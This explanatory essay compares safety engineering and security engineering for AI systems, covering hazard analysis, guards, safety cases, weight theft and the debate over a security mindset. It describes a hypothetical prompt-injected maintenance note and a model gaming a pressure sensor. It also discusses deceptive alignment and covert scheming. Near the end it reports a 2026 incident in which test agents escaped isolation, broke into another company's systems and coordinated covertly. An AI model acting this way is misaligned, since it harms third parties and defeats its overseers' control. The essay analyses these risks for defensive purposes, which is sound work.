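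She also thinks AI developers have borrowed security methods carelessly. Some have proposed ranking a model's harms with DREAD, a scoring scheme for security threats. Khlaaf objects that the scores are subjective and rate individual weaknesses without examining the design as a whole. In security, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful answers and then retraining it. Khlaaf would call that stress testing, since it explores what the model does at the edges of normal use.

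Khlaaf keeps threat modelling as part of a wider safety analysis. She treats threats as one kind of hazard, as in security-informed safety, because an attacker can manipulate a model into hurting someone. This is reasonable in principle, but users of STPA-Sec found deliberate causes the hardest part of the analysis, and a safety team that classes attackers as one more hazard may not study them closely enough.

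### Why alignment is not enough

AI researchers often use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf considers alignment a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system meets that requirement.

She illustrates the difference with an automated car. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. At the reactor, a model told to maximise production by the company could do so perfectly and still leave too little margin for a cooling failure.

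Aviation offers some support for this distinction. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. It attributes accidents involving software to requirements that did not cover all the hazards. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not addressed the danger that one faulty sensor could trigger the flight control software.

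An alignment researcher could answer that human values include not hurting people, so a fully aligned model would leave a safe margin without being told. Khlaaf replies that a well-meant specification can still have harmful consequences that nobody has explored, and that a risk assessment is necessary however good the intentions are. Her reply is a strong argument for a separate check, but a weaker one for her further claim that alignment should not count as part of safety. If a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, that mismatch is a possible cause of harm, and a hazard analysis should include it.

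### Which safety methods fit

Khlaaf recommends borrowing only some of safety engineering's methods. Failure mode and effects analysis, for example, suits valves because engineers know what a valve is for and roughly how often it sticks. A trained model has no comparable parts, and its failures are systematic because they come from its design and training data.

The software techniques that IEC 61508 prescribes do not transfer well to machine learning either. Code reviews and formal proofs are meant for programs whose behaviour engineers determine when they write the code. Khlaaf says that engineers design how a machine learning model learns, but not what it learns. Developers should therefore apply the same rigour to the training data, for example by recording where the data came from and whom they represent. Ordinary software checks still matter for the code around the model. In one case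 she cites, a calculation in an automated vehicle produced a value that was not a number, and the vehicle accelerated out of control.

Khlaaf recommends hazard analysis of the whole system within an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it should work properly. Such domains come from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She extends the idea to other AI systems with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the personal characteristics that could expose someone to discrimination, and the assets at stake. Analysts go through combinations of these and record the hazards they find.

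| Hazard | Trigger | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The training images for a skin cancer detector do not represent all skin tones | A doctor uses it on a patient who is not white | The detector misses a cancer |
| An invalid number reaches a vehicle's speed limit setting | A calculation lacks precision | The vehicle accelerates and injures someone |
| Workers who label training data have to read hateful material about their own gender identity | The developer is training a model to recognise such material | Lasting psychological harm |

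None of these involves an attacker, and the third can happen before anybody uses the model.

The analysts then rate each hazard for severity and frequency, on scales adapted from an American military standard. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the cancer detector 2B, a critical harm that is probable. The team adds protections and rates the hazard again, repeating this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

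The method is more useful for finding hazards than for ranking them, because its frequency rating is weak. Khlaaf accepts that estimating how often an AI system will cause harm is an open problem and leaves it outside her paper. Until someone solves it, a rating such as B is a judgement, with the same drawbacks as the risk matrices in industrial security.

STPA is another way to find hazards, and it needs no failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied it to two machine learning systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one that recognises faces for criminal investigations. In both, they found previously unrecognised hazards that arose from how people and institutions used the system.

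In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius used STPA to analyse an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) working inside an AI company, as described in a published sketch of a safety case. He listed the unsafe control actions in that arrangement and traced how some of them could come about. He concluded that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside tests of what models can do. The deployment was hypothetical, so the study shows that STPA can be applied to such a system, but not that it would prevent an accident.

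### Trust the guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that hazard analysis comes first, but they concentrate on what to do about a model that nobody fully understands. In conventional systems, understanding the design makes up for the limits of testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are 95% confident that a flight control program contains no faults, n hours of failure-free testing make another 10n hours without failure likely. A new type of aircraft might need to fly 100,000 hours without failure in its first year, when few are in service, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's record then helps to justify a second year of operation.

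Nobody can have that kind of confidence in a neural network, the mathematical structure inside most modern AI, because its developers cannot explain its behaviour in enough detail. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore want engineers to treat the model as an untrusted component and surround it with simpler, well-understood components called guards. A guard checks what the model is doing while it runs and steps in if a safety limit is at risk. They describe this as working towards the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI", and consider aligning an opaque model an intractable problem.

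The reactor's trip is a guard of this kind. The company tolerates one burst in 20,000 years, and no test could show that a language model is that careful. But the two-channel trip fails on only 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. Without credit for the relief valve, the number of times a year that the pressure may reach 15 bar is:

5 × 10⁻⁵ / (2.4 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.21

That is about once in five years. Cooling failures already account for nearly half of that rate, which leaves room for roughly one dangerous mistake by the model every nine years. The company could collect useful evidence about a rate like that from a good simulator or several similar plants. The calculation is valid only if the model's mistakes cannot also disable the trip, so the model must not be able to change the pressure limit.

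Another example from Bloomfield and Rushby is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave that airspace and can then take over the steering. Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. For instance, an automated shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians.

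On an open road, the guard needs data on where pedestrians are, and usually only another AI system can provide it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other" and never correctly predicted her path. A simple emergency brake does not need to classify what is ahead, but it helps in only some kinds of accident. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

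Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different guards in layers, while accepting that nobody can say how much safety this adds in a particular case. They also recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that give warning before a serious failure. For example, a safety case might include the claim that a car will not hit pedestrians, and also the claim that it keeps at least a metre away from them. Frequent breaches of the second claim by one car suggest dirty sensors, and frequent breaches across the fleet suggest that the safety case is wrong.

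Standards committees have moved in the same direction. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In January 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety that sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but engineers can state the properties the AI needs and find ways to achieve them. Engineers cannot yet do this for the third. The report also describes architectures in which a supervising function keeps an AI component within safe limits. It sets no requirements, but the committee planned a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Car makers have had a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. A large language model would be hard to place in either of the first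 two classes, so these documents are most useful for narrower systems, such as a camera that stops a robot when someone comes near.

### What frontier safety cases lack

AI developers have already borrowed the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviewed this work by the standards of safety engineering and found that it had adopted the term "safety case" more fully than the method behind it.

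Their main complaint is that the cases begin too late. Developers train a model, test it for dangerous abilities shortly before release, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing serious. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development as well as flight tests. In their view, a safety case should cover earlier decisions, such as the choice of training data, and continue until the developer withdraws the model. Buhl and colleagues include design and training in their definition of development, so this criticism applies more to how people have used the idea than to the idea itself.

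Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. Some authors count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This leaves unclear whether a model with the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once the expected damage is large enough, and who decides. Sometimes the argument is missing, as in one template that uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without explaining why the results justify it.

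Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have suggested that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people who control it.

The top-level claim in their own example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events under it. In the first, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

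A developer would deal with deceptive alignment in the same order as any other hazard:

1. Eliminate it if possible, for instance by changing the training that encourages it.
2. Otherwise reduce its likelihood or the damage it could do. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which cut the rate of covert scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training models to reason about written rules.
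3. Record the risk that remains, and have a named person decide whether to accept it.

This gives developers a place to write down a danger they might otherwise discuss only in research papers, but it does not solve the problem of measuring that danger. A stuck valve fails its proof test, whereas a deceptive model might pass because it has recognised the test and behaved well. The fall from 10% to 1% therefore cannot count as a tenfold risk reduction, as it could for a relief valve.

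Feakins and colleagues run into a similar difficulty with severity. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the risk would seem to be infinite. They answer with the British principle that companies must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, stopping when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. But any measure that reduces the chance of an infinite loss is worth more than it costs, so a company could never stop. The principle can help only after somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe or sets a limit on its probability.

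The record of safety cases in other industries is mixed as well. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people who wrote it had largely assumed the Nimrod was already safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, fears that safety cases would have a similar effect on AI developers and would prefer that developers publish reports on the risks. Feakins and colleagues share the worry about "paper safety" but see it as a reason to do the underlying risk assessment properly.

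### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI took up safety cases after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

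Applying safety cases to training partly answers the complaint that they start too late. However, OpenAI did not yet require them for training to go ahead. It had paused training of its most advanced models, and The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that training resumed on 1 October, two days after the company called safety cases an aspiration.

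By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring when it is less sure of a model's alignment. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, except that they would give up on alignment and OpenAI has not. Some of the layers of protection are conventional, such as cutting the training computers off from the internet. Others are AI systems that need assurance themselves, such as the agents that The Tribune describes reading transcripts for signs of trouble.

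### No domain, no failure rate, no specification

Critics can accept all of this for a reactor or a car and still doubt that it works for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional safety process in eight steps, and each is hard to carry out for such a model.

| Step | For the reactor's trip | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the surroundings | The vessel, the chemicals and the staff | The developer does not know who will use it or where |
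| 2. State what the system must do | Stop the feed | Almost anything a user asks |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | Overpressure | They depend on the use |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Act at 15 bar and fail on at most one demand in 2,000 | Nobody has agreed on a tolerable rate of harm |
| 5. Check that these cover the hazards | Review by engineers who know the process | Impossible while the hazards are unknown |
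| 6. Specify how the system works | Drawings and program design | Training produces the behaviour |
| 7. Verify the result | Tests, backed by knowledge of the design | Tests with little such knowledge |
| 8. Make the assurance case | Combine the evidence | Most of the evidence is missing |

On the missing domain, Khlaaf replies that nobody should try to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This works for a hospital that buys a model to read scans, but the developer of a public chatbot would have too many uses to assess.

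Bloomfield and Rushby offer developers two shortcuts. One is to analyse a range of representative applications in detail, including everyday ones, since a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people suffer it. The other comes from nuclear engineering, where designers choose the worst credible events, such as the largest likely tsunami, and show that the plant can survive them. Security engineers also reason from the worst case, but they start from the attacker. But designers can choose the wrong events. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the one its operators had prepared for. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that, for AI, it may be difficult to list enough events to cover the possibilities.

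Not knowing the model's failure rate matters less where a guard can provide most of the protection, as the trip does at the reactor. The company then needs to know only that the model seldom makes dangerous mistakes, and can rely on equipment whose failures engineers understand to meet the demanding reliability target.

Guards also reduce the need for a specification, because engineers can define a region in which the system is safe, and detect when it is about to leave that region, without defining everything the model should do. Doctors similarly monitor a patient's temperature, pulse and breathing without following every process in the body. An AI developer might specify that no message from a training run may reach the internet, which ordinary network equipment can check.

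Many of the harms people fear from general-purpose models have no such boundary. No instrument measures whether medical advice is misleading or whether code will help a burglar. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct results are not easy to specify or check for agents doing office work or research, and that a model can cause harm by doing its job well for the wrong person. They expect the checking to involve more AI, and want the checkers to differ from the model and be demonstrably more reliable. Nobody can yet demonstrate such reliability to the standard safety engineers expect of a trip.

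## The case for borrowing from security engineering

An AI system that checks another model's work has to catch accidental errors and withstand people who want to get past it. Security engineers have decades of experience with such people. There are three arguments for borrowing from them: users attack models, thieves want to steal them, and a capable system may find ways around its safeguards. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong, and each calls for different precautions.

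### Users attack models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. At the reactor, where a language model adjusts the feed and the cooling, a supplier's maintenance note might contain hidden instructions to ignore the last temperature reading and increase the feed.

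Suppose the developer tests the model on 10,000 ordinary notes and it handles them all properly. If future notes resemble those, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That is good evidence about notes from honest suppliers, but it provides nearly no assurance against someone who keeps rewriting a note until it works. If one variation in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker who generates them at random has a 63% chance of success within 10,000 tries. Most attackers would need fewer, because they can use each failure to work out what to change. They can then use the successful note against every copy of the model, just as a wrong pressure limit defeats every trip that runs the same program.

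Worst-case testing measures how much effort it takes to make the model fail at all, rather than how often it fails on typical inputs. Testers search for a failing input, and in a good test they know how the defences work, since real attackers can often find out. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it around a particular defence. Blocking every jailbreak already on the internet is much easier for a filter than withstanding adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

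A useful result would include whether the testers succeeded and what skill, time, budget and access they had. If they fail, the developer learns only that this team found nothing with those resources. A penetration test on a plant has the same limitation.

How much this matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot is rude to someone who spent a week provoking it, the average rate of rudeness is still the more useful figure. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, one persistent user may be enough to cause serious harm. At the reactor, the trip still protects the vessel from a wrong adjustment, whoever caused it. But the company can no longer assume the model will make a dangerous mistake only once every nine years, because an attacker can send a new note whenever they like.

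The argument therefore supports worst-case tests for the most serious kinds of misuse. It does not cover harm to people in ordinary use, which is why Khlaaf wants threat modelling to be only one part of a hazard analysis.

### Models are worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND said costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

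The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy of the weights. A safety case that relies on them does not cover that copy. An analysis of malfunctions would probably miss this, because the model works exactly as it did before.

RAND counts at least one case already, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

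RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff and taking over the building by military force. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for five categories of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each category.

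| Security level | Attacker the defences should withstand | Attacker's budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups on a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

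Each protective measure generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically carry out the attack it stops. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond the first three categories of attacker but within reach of states, so a company aiming for level 3 has less reason to defend against them.

RAND grades defences by the kind of attacker they can stop, as IEC 62443 does, and its scale fits some attackers just as badly. It puts disgruntled employees in the same category as criminal syndicates, but an employee who already has access to the weights may not need a budget to steal them.

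The feasibility scores are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. RAND warns against using known attacks to settle the disagreement, because many of its national security experts said that most of the state operations they knew about had never become public. The scores also describe a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If ten independent operations each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed.

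Little public information exists about which levels AI developers have reached. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections against criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, and said these did not cover states that target the company specifically. The attackers it named are close to those in RAND's level 3. But both companies were describing what they intend to withstand, which is a target level in IEC 62443's terms, and an outsider needs to know the achieved level.

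In her talk *Security* for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart prefaces her own estimate by saying that the information is "not publicly stated anywhere". She also says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though she expects this to become less common. A model could be stolen from one of these machines even if the company's data centre is well secured.

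AI companies have more to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method to the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve their models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these and proposes five more security levels. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when they leave its network, but an engineer can give away a training technique in a short conversation.

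This is the least controversial of the three arguments because it does not depend on how the model behaves. It applies only when a developer keeps the model's weights private, since guarding its own copy achieves nothing once the weights are published.

### When the system does the searching

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks AI developers need what the security expert Bruce Schneier called a security mindset. He makes this argument in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional.

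The professional asks the philanthropist to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and to suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs make it misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might. The professional adds that the attacker's intelligence matters less than the "optimization part". Any process that systematically selects for unusual states can find failures that random trials would not.

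The dialogue then distinguishes a security mindset from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the file of passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. They could encrypt that key too and hide a second one, and so on up to seven, but an intruder who can read the first two keys can probably read the others. (In IEC 61508's terms, this is a common-cause failure.) A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a value that the computer can calculate from the password but cannot easily turn back into it. The system then does not depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

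Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to become much more powerful overnight, while nobody was watching, he replied that a design should not depend on that guess. The system should measure its own improvement, stop once it passes a set amount, and wait for a person to check the result. It should also use only methods that its operators have approved, because a list of forbidden methods would leave out the dangerous ones nobody has thought of. Developers should never build a system that looks for ways to hurt them and then count on it finding none.

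The first of two easily confused claims is that strong optimisation finds rare failures, whatever the system's goals. Suppose the reactor's model can choose from ten million combinations of settings, and ten of them disturb the flow around the pressure sensor so that it reads too low. A random choice would pick one of those ten one time in a million. A model that searches for the highest production with a measured pressure below 15 bar could easily pick one, because those settings let it push the reaction harder without the reading going up. This requires neither a hostile aim nor any information in the model that the sensor is wrong.

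The second claim is that the system has goals opposed to those of its developers and treats the safeguards as obstacles. Neither the sensor example nor the kilobyte program supports this. The claim needs separate evidence about the kinds of goals training produces. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not supply that evidence by itself.

The two claims also lead to different precautions. If only the first is true, the company should test the model while it is optimising hard, and check the settings it chooses most often against a second sensor of a different type. If the second is true as well, the model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. The company would then have to treat it much like an intruder who already has a login, giving it as few permissions as possible and no way to alter the records of its actions.

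### Does machine learning behave like computer security?

The best-known objection comes from the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol can ruin it. Researchers can add together the changes from separate training runs to give one model several skills. They can often double a model's size without adjusting anything else, and larger models tend to be more robust.

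These examples show that neural networks tolerate many changes that would break other systems. They are weaker evidence about how networks hold up when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make them fail. Yudkowsky's imaginary program also survives almost any random input, but it fails on a tiny fraction that someone could search for.

Pope's stronger argument is that no adversary is searching for flaws in the training method. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will adapt until it blocks hardly any. But if a training method gives a model human-compatible values 99% of the time, using it does not make it less effective, because the training process does not adapt to thwart the developer. Pope accepts that users attack models after release, but those attacks come from the users, not the model.

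Pope also thinks that perfect resistance to attack is too high a standard. Torture or starvation could probably make any person act badly, but nobody concludes from this that all people have bad values. He cares about whether a system tries to avoid the situations that would corrupt it.

One reader objected in the comments on Pope's post that computer security differs from other software engineering because the system is "thinking back". An AI system is intelligent by design, the reader wrote, so an alignment method might stop working once the model reasons about it. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that it would call for a security mindset, but he wants developers to avoid creating one. The reader agreed that training itself is neutral, but argued that most choices of training data and objective would produce a misaligned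 system, so developers need a security mindset when they make those choices.

By the end, the disagreement was mostly about how often training goes wrong. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, had already distinguished that question from the problem of overseeing a misaligned model. The risk from training depends on how common dangerous models are among those it could produce, because training is not aimed at producing them. If half of the possible models were aligned, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. But if a misaligned model already exists and can look for ways past its overseers, blocking only some of those ways achieves little. Shlegeris thinks ten clever people checking such a model's proposals for hidden dangers would probably miss one.

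This seems the right way to divide the question. Developers can reason about training in terms of averages, as Pope argues, but they cannot reason about a hostile model that way, as Yudkowsky argues. However, a developer has to decide how to treat a new model before knowing whether it is hostile.

Pope's 99% would also be less reassuring than it sounds. A developer who used the method for 100 separate models would have a 63% chance of at least one failure, if failures were independent. Pope suggests several ways to improve on 99%, including training several models and having them check one another. With three models and a majority vote, independent failures would produce a bad majority only about once in 3,400 cases. But if half the failures came from a shared cause, such as the same flawed training data, a bad majority would occur about once in 200 cases. Models that one company trains in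 the same way are unlikely to be as independent as two valves.

Another of Pope's objections is harder to answer. When someone breaks into a computer, everyone can see that the defence failed. In alignment research, people often disagree about whether a result shows a failure. Some treat a successful jailbreak as proof that current training methods do not work, while Pope does not. Security engineers have learned a great deal by breaking systems, and alignment researchers cannot learn as quickly this way if they do not agree on what counts as a failure.

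Later critics have also complained about a lack of evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the dispute because they were defending their own work in AI. Their complaint is still partly justified for the claim about opposed goals, but it is much weaker against the claim about rare failures, which successful attacks on models directly support.

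### No natural stopping point

Someone who accepts all three arguments still has to decide how much protection is enough. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's security professional says that making a new kind of system robust adds at least two years or 50% to the development time, whichever is less, and means giving up features. The professional says that OpenBSD, an operating system built with security as the first priority, cannot do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code carefully enough. The professional agrees that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for a product that cannot hurt anyone or lose anything valuable.

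Critics think the same tolerance should extend much further. A reader with experience of fraud prevention made this point in a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Companies know roughly how much they lose to fraud each year. If the sum is small, they do not buy every precaution their security experts would like, and this has not caused the financial system to collapse.

Some security specialists are just as impatient with unlimited threats. Schneier's *Mickens on Security* reprints a joke in which the computer scientist James Mickens divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password and some caution with strange emails are probably enough against everyone else, but in the joke nothing works against Mossad.

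Safety engineering has a better rule, at least in theory, for when to stop adding protection. The chemical company tolerates one burst in 20,000 years, so it can stop once its calculated risk meets that target. But the calculation needs a probability, which the company has for a sticking valve but not for a determined attacker. AI developers therefore cannot simply apply safety engineers' idea of tolerable risk to attacks.

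Security engineers can specify the strongest attacker they will defend against and design their defences for that attacker. A developer that chooses RAND's level 3 knows which measures it needs and which attacks it has decided not to defend against. It could set a similar limit for jailbreaks, such as a month's work by a team of a certain size and skill. Both limits are judgements and don't provide a failure rate, but people outside the company can at least see them and argue that they are too low.

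This works less well if the attacker is the AI system itself. A criminal gang's budget may not change much from one year to the next, but each new model may be better than the last at finding gaps. Safeguards that were enough for one model may not be enough for its successor, so the developer has to reconsider the limit for each new model.

Yudkowsky would reply that the burden comes mostly from ordinary paranoia, which adds another defense for every attack someone imagines. Removing an assumption can take less work. A password hash is simpler than seven hidden keys, and a mechanical pressure switch on the reactor removes several worries about the network. This is good advice where such a design exists, but for a model that does open-ended research, a short list of approved methods would rule out much of the work people want it to do.

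Shlegeris offers another defence of assuming the worst case. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Researchers can test an alignment method against a hostile model for the same reason. This argument applies more to research than to spending, and it does not oblige a company to pay for worst-case protection in every product it sells.

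The company can stop fairly early at the reactor, because a separate trip limits the damage from a wrong adjustment, whether a jailbreak, a faulty sensor or the model's own goals caused it. Developers have no such safeguard for stolen weights, because they cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

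## Do the assumptions of either tradition hold for AI systems?

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) ask developers and regulators to cover the aims of both disciplines explicitly, though they do not expect everyone to agree on definitions. They compare safety and security in four respects.

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| What people protect | The outside world, from the system | The system, from attackers |
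| Threats they consider | Mostly accidents | Deliberate attacks |
| How they frame the problem | Reduce the usual amount of harm | Limit the worst an attacker can do |
| Governance in aviation, as an example | Maintenance standards and operating procedures | Passenger screening and cockpit locks |

The difference in what people protect helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics say the bomb-making instructions people get out of a chatbot are too crude to be dangerous. They may be right, but a security engineer would still say the guardrail failed, and developers may later rely on similar guardrails to prevent something much worse.

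Qi and colleagues also want developers to judge each safeguard separately against accidents and attacks. Alignment training and filters, for example, reduce accidental harm even though jailbreaks get past them. The distinction between accidents and attacks is blurred in practice, because some people give a chatbot strange prompts out of curiosity or for fun.

Let L(x) be the harm a model does when it receives input x. Safety work usually tries to reduce the average of L(x) over the inputs that developers expect, while security work tries to reduce the maximum of L(x) over the inputs an attacker could choose. Suppose one filter stops 99.9% of harmful requests but always lets a certain rewording through, while another stops 95% however people word them. The first is better on average but doesn't stop anyone who finds the rewording. Developers cannot always improve both measures at once. For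 example, training an image classifier on deliberately misleading pictures makes it harder to fool but often less accurate on ordinary ones.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the disciplines by intent instead. Safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks. They accept that each kind of failure can cause the other. Someone who hijacks an automated car can make it crash, and a model that trusts its inputs too readily is easier to attack with hidden instructions.

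A system that acts against its own safeguards is hard to place in either paper's division between safety and security. Lin and colleagues class misaligned objectives as a safety problem because no malicious person is involved, and Qi and colleagues also list rogue AI under safety. But many safety methods assume that the source of a failure does not react to the defence. Lin and colleagues illustrate safety with a checksum and security with a message authentication code, but a capable model could recalculate a checksum as easily as a human attacker could.

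### How institutions divide the work

NIST, the American standards institute, lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework. Qi and colleagues report that the framework refers people working on safety to fields such as transport and healthcare, and recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for security. American research funding has been divided in the same way. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on protecting them from adversaries, which the defence research agency DARPA funded separately.

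The risk is that each institution assumes another is dealing with attacks. American medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on both safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it write one framework for risks such as chemical weapons and loss of control, but they commit to safety measures and security measures separately. The security commitment covers insider threats, including a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems.

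In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its priorities. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of the institute's work would still be safety work under Qi and colleagues' definition, because it concerns harm that AI could do to people.

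### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each AI agent receives a known flaw in a program and has to develop a working attack. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off, on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

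*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

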